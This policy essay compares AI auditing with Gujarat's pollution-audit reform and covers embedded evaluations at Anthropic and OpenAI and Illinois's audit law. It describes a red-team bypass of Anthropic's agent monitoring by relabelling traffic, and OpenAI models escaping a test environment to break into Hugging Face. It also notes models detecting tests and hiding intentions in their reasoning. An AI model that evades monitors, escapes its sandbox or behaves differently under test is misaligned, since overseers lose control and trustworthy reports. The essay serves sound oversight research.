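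In Gujarat, many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, but the repeat readings didn't cluster there, which showed that the auditors had misreported. In AI, one danger estimate just below a threshold proves very little, such as the 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic against a threshold of 2. If dozens of developers' estimates fell just below their thresholds while outsiders' estimates were scattered on both sides, the pattern would be hard to explain innocently. Far too few estimates have been published to make that comparison today, and some thresholds aren't numerical.

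### What Gujarat's reform would need in AI

Gujarat could reward accuracy because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. An outsider can likewise recheck a benchmark score by running the same questions on the same model with the same settings. This would catch a score the developer misreported but not contamination, so the recheck also needs new questions of equal difficulty.

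Some AI evaluations have no agreed true value. For example, no one can directly measure whether the risk of a model sabotaging its developer's research is "low". A second evaluator can only offer another opinion, and paying the first for matching it would reward agreement rather than accuracy, as vendors do when they judge raters against the majority. Randomly assigning evaluators and paying them a fixed fee could still reduce the pressure to please the developer, but an accuracy bonus would need stronger evidence, such as later discoveries about the same model.

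AI models are also harder to test by surprise. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have switched on their filters for the day, but the colleges arrived unannounced. An AI model may recognise a test from its content, even if its developer gets no warning. If the developer shares records of the model's ordinary use, evaluators could compare them with its behaviour in tests.

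Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year, and more volunteered than the reformed system needed. AI has only a few specialised outside evaluators, and they aren't interchangeable, since a group that studies biological weapons may know little about hacking. Each would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI, although they also give the evaluator more time to grow close to the developer.

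An auditor's fee has to cover the cost of the work. Duflo and colleagues could estimate a fair price from the regulator's charges for sampling. They put the full cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. No comparable price list exists for a thorough evaluation of a frontier AI model, and if the fee is too low, evaluators won't be able to afford the necessary tests, just as auditors under the old system couldn't afford to take the measurements.

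Finally, someone has to be able to act on an honest report. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the study, so the owners had reason to care what an auditor wrote. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former head of the pollution board in Bihar, another Indian state, told Mongabay-India that auditors' information achieves little unless the authorities act on it. A randomly assigned AI evaluator would have the same problem if the developer could release the model despite an alarming result.

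## Outside audits of AI developers, and who appoints them

While a benchmark score describes a model, an audit checks the company behind it, including whether it ran the tests it reported, whether its safeguards are switched on and whether staff follow its published safety policy. Auditors need private information for this. For example, Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its own filters, and someone running benchmarks from outside would probably never have found it.

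*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, sets out what such an audit should cover. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and check whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would also examine models that only the developer's staff use, and how its managers make safety decisions.

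The proposal grades audits by four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence readers can place in the result. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The proposal recommends that audits of the most advanced developers reach level 2 soon. At that level, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's word and assesses the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

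An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its filters. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would make them disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a friendly auditor. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The proposal doesn't settle who should pay auditors, and only calls for urgent exploration of ways to make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its contributors work for groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more work if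 audits became standard.

### A desk inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that outside evaluators should work within the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators could test live systems, read internal records and question employees.

METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. That system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so changing one setting to give an agent's traffic a different label hid it from the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than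 24 hours.

An evaluator who sends questions to a finished model over the internet can't see any of this, or how the model behaved during training. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can also learn to stop writing down its bad intentions while still acting on them, so an evaluator who sees only the final version may miss a problem that was visible earlier in training.

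The second embedded assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI let them return to clear up questions and gave them a fuller set of records.

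Even on site, they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both assessments were small, and the developers agreed to each one separately. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has also promised ongoing access.

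### What an embedded evaluator could lose

In the model of silence, working inside the company lowers C, the cost of checking, because the evidence is easier to reach. But it can raise G, because the evaluator has a desk, daily access and friendly colleagues to lose. If C falls from 2 to 1, G rises from 10 to 15 and L stays at 40, the evaluator gains from silence whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%, up from 30% before. An embedded evaluator could therefore find more problems but have more reason to play them down.

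*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating the evaluators, though each replacement has to learn the company's systems from scratch. It also suggests a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer. Senior US bank examiners face a one-year ban on being paid by some of the banks they supervised, but a similar rule could discourage people from joining a field that has few recruits. A third option is to have the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer review the findings. This keeps experienced evaluators in place, but the reviewers may not know what their embedded colleague left out.

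None of these measures stops the developer from ending the arrangement. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and the plant can't remove them, but an AI developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can send them away. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading developers, describes developers as choosing when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. A company with that choice may invite evaluators when it expects favorable results.

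The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, set the 2025 minimum conditions on model access, result-based pay and recusal that Dave and colleagues mention. In 2026 the Forum added conditions for embedded assessments. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and any reward that depends on their findings.

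Current practice doesn't always meet these conditions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any private information beyond an agreed description of the work, which left the evaluators well short of full editorial control. Even an evaluator who meets every condition could worry about not being invited back.

### What the law requires

Illinois has passed the first US law requiring large AI developers to undergo an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the yearly audits don't start until January 1, 2028, so nobody has carried one out yet.

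The audit duty covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the Illinois, California and New York laws together amount to a national standard because these companies sell the same models everywhere.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The fee can't depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The rule would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it's less clear whether it would exclude a company that sells the developer training data.

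The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. Those rules require the developer to write and follow a safety framework, but the developer sets the framework's danger thresholds. A company with vague thresholds could therefore pass more easily than one that commits to a number.

The same rules forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor might therefore have to judge whether a statement like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which METR criticised, complies with the rules.

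Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and security details but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. The state is also entitled only to the redacted version. *Frontier AI Auditing* would give some regulators the full report.

A bad audit report doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue at which the audit requirement begins. For the earlier example of a model earning $1 million a day, the largest fine for a first violation would cost less than a two-day delay.

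The European Union relies on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code makes exceptions, including for a developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified. The promise covers tests of the model, not a yearly audit of the company. In June 2026, about a year after the code came out, the European Commission was still asking experts what should count as independent and qualified (*Call for participants*, 2026).

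California and New York have no audit requirement. Developers there have to report on their own safety practices and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They also send California summaries, every three months by default, of how they assess the risks of using their models internally. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a move from making companies describe their safety procedures to making them show that the procedures work.

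| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What must be published | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, regardless of the result | Summary and redacted report | No automatic penalty; the attorney general can sue over violations |
| EU code | Developer | Left to the developer and evaluator | A summary of the developer's own report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | No automatic penalty; the Commission can demand changes or impose fines under the AI Act |
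| California | Nobody; no audit required | Nobody | Developer's own safety framework and reports | There is no audit report to act on |
| New York | Nobody; no audit required | Nobody | Developer's own safety framework and reports | There is no audit report to act on |
| Random assignment with pooled pay, as in Gujarat | A lottery | A central pool, at a flat rate | Nothing; the report goes to the regulator | The regulator can close the plant or cut off its power |

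Congress could still overrule Illinois. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. If a similar bill became law before 2028, the first Illinois audit might never happen.

### Why developers supported the law

*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill. The state's House of Representatives then passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

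A cynic might say they expected the audits to be easy. According to the local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments to the bill addressed concerns raised by Anthropic, Republican senators, a campaign group and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified who could conduct audits, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The report doesn't identify who asked for which change, and a bill about auditing complicated companies probably needed some clarification.

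Developers that already invite outside evaluators also have a legitimate commercial reason to support compulsory audits. While audits are voluntary, these developers risk bad publicity and lawsuits that rivals avoid by keeping evaluators out. A developer that cleans its benchmark scores faces the same problem when its competitors don't clean theirs. A law requiring audits of every developer would remove the disadvantage of volunteering for them.

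### Letting someone else choose

Illinois has therefore chosen roughly the system that Gujarat had before its trial, when plants picked and paid their own auditors. The Illinois ban on result-based pay won't stop an auditor from favoring a developer in the hope of being hired again next year. Gujarat's old rules made plants change auditors after three years, but Illinois lets an AI developer keep the same auditor indefinitely. The developer can also replace an auditor after a single critical report.

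Levi and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, so that they can fix problems early. But a developer could also apply best-of-N selection to auditors, as it can to models, by holding trial audits with three firms in 2027, publishing none of them and hiring the most lenient for 2028. If each firm independently had an even chance of accepting a borderline practice, there would be an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one would accept it, even if all three were honest.

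Illinois already has part of what it would need for pooled payment. The Act requires large developers to share the cost of administering it by paying fees to the state's emergency management agency. The legislature could let the agency collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors. Pooling the money while developers still chose the auditor would probably achieve less, since fixed prices didn't stop New York's garages from being lenient.

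A lottery would be harder to arrange with so few evaluators. If only four groups could do the job and two of them had ties to the developer, the agency would be choosing between two. The agency would also have to decide who is competent. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" but sets up no body to license auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is qualified.

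Until there are more auditors, a fixed term might be a compromise. If the developer chose an auditor but couldn't dismiss it for three years, the auditor would have little to fear from publishing a critical report in the first two. The pressure to please the developer would return in the third year unless the law also barred reappointment. Unlike a lottery, a fixed term would still let the developer pick a lenient auditor at the start.

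### Can outside evaluation make things worse?

Some people who want much stricter control of AI think outside evaluation does harm. They argue that a developer can point to its evaluators as proof that it is careful, even though it controls their access and doesn't have to act on their findings. Evaluators who need that access have a reason to soften their public criticism. These critics think a developer should have to show that its model is safe, but currently it can continue unless somebody else shows that the model is dangerous.

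The first part of this objection depends on how strict the audits are. Suppose half of all developers follow their safety frameworks, and an auditor passes 95% of those that do. If a strict auditor also passes 20% of the others, a developer that passes has about an 83% chance of being compliant. If a lenient auditor passes 80% of the others, the chance is only about 54%, compared with 50% before the audit. Both auditors issue the same certificate, so a reader who takes the lenient audit for a strict one would put the chance at 83%, which is further from the truth than the 50% they would have assumed with no audit.

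Defenders of evaluation reply that no government can enforce a safety rule without people who know how to check compliance. A regulator starting from nothing would have to develop tests, learn how developers' systems work and find out which kinds of access matter before it could enforce anything. METR's three weeks at Anthropic showed that an outsider could find real gaps in a developer's monitoring. Lawmakers may also be more willing to demand audits if they can see that qualified auditors exist.

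This reply has become stronger since Illinois passed its law, because critics can no longer say that no US law requires these audits. But the law's passage doesn't prove that voluntary evaluation led to it. The critics' other complaint also still largely holds, since a developer can fail an audit and launch its next model the same day. The argument about capacity would be more convincing if lawmakers later used that capacity to stop or delay something.

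In the meantime, evaluators can partly address the objection by saying what they didn't check, publishing what access the developer refused, and declining to let the developer quote a pass without those limits. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood described their limited access and the significance of the redactions. A statement that only confirms a review took place would be the worst option, because it lends the evaluator's name to the developer without telling anyone what the evaluator found.

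### Secrets, costs and a short list of auditors

Developers worry that evaluators will carry away trade secrets or that a court will demand their reports. A court made Capital One, a US bank, hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The Illinois Act lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read documents on company premises. Those precautions make leaks less likely, but an auditor without notes may struggle to support a critical finding when the developer disputes it.

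Auditors also have information to protect from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most work on access has focused on the developer's security and overlooked the evaluator's. An embedded evaluator who works on a company laptop that logs every action may reveal tests that were meant to be new to the next model. Evaluators could keep a few tests off the developer's machines, or use them once and then retire them.

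Developers can probably afford the audits. Even if a full audit cost $5 million, which is only a guess, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois covers. Staff time may be harder to spare, because the developer has to vet the evaluators, set up their access and pull engineers off other work to answer questions. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the burden will probably be relatively heavier for evaluators, which may have to take people off research and pre-release tests.

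That paper nevertheless recommends a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A yearly audit leaves gaps long enough for a developer to release more than one model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. But placing two full-time evaluators at each of five developers would take ten people with skills close to those of a senior safety researcher. The developers also want to hire these people and can usually pay them more. METR has been involved in both embedded assessments so far, the first with one person.
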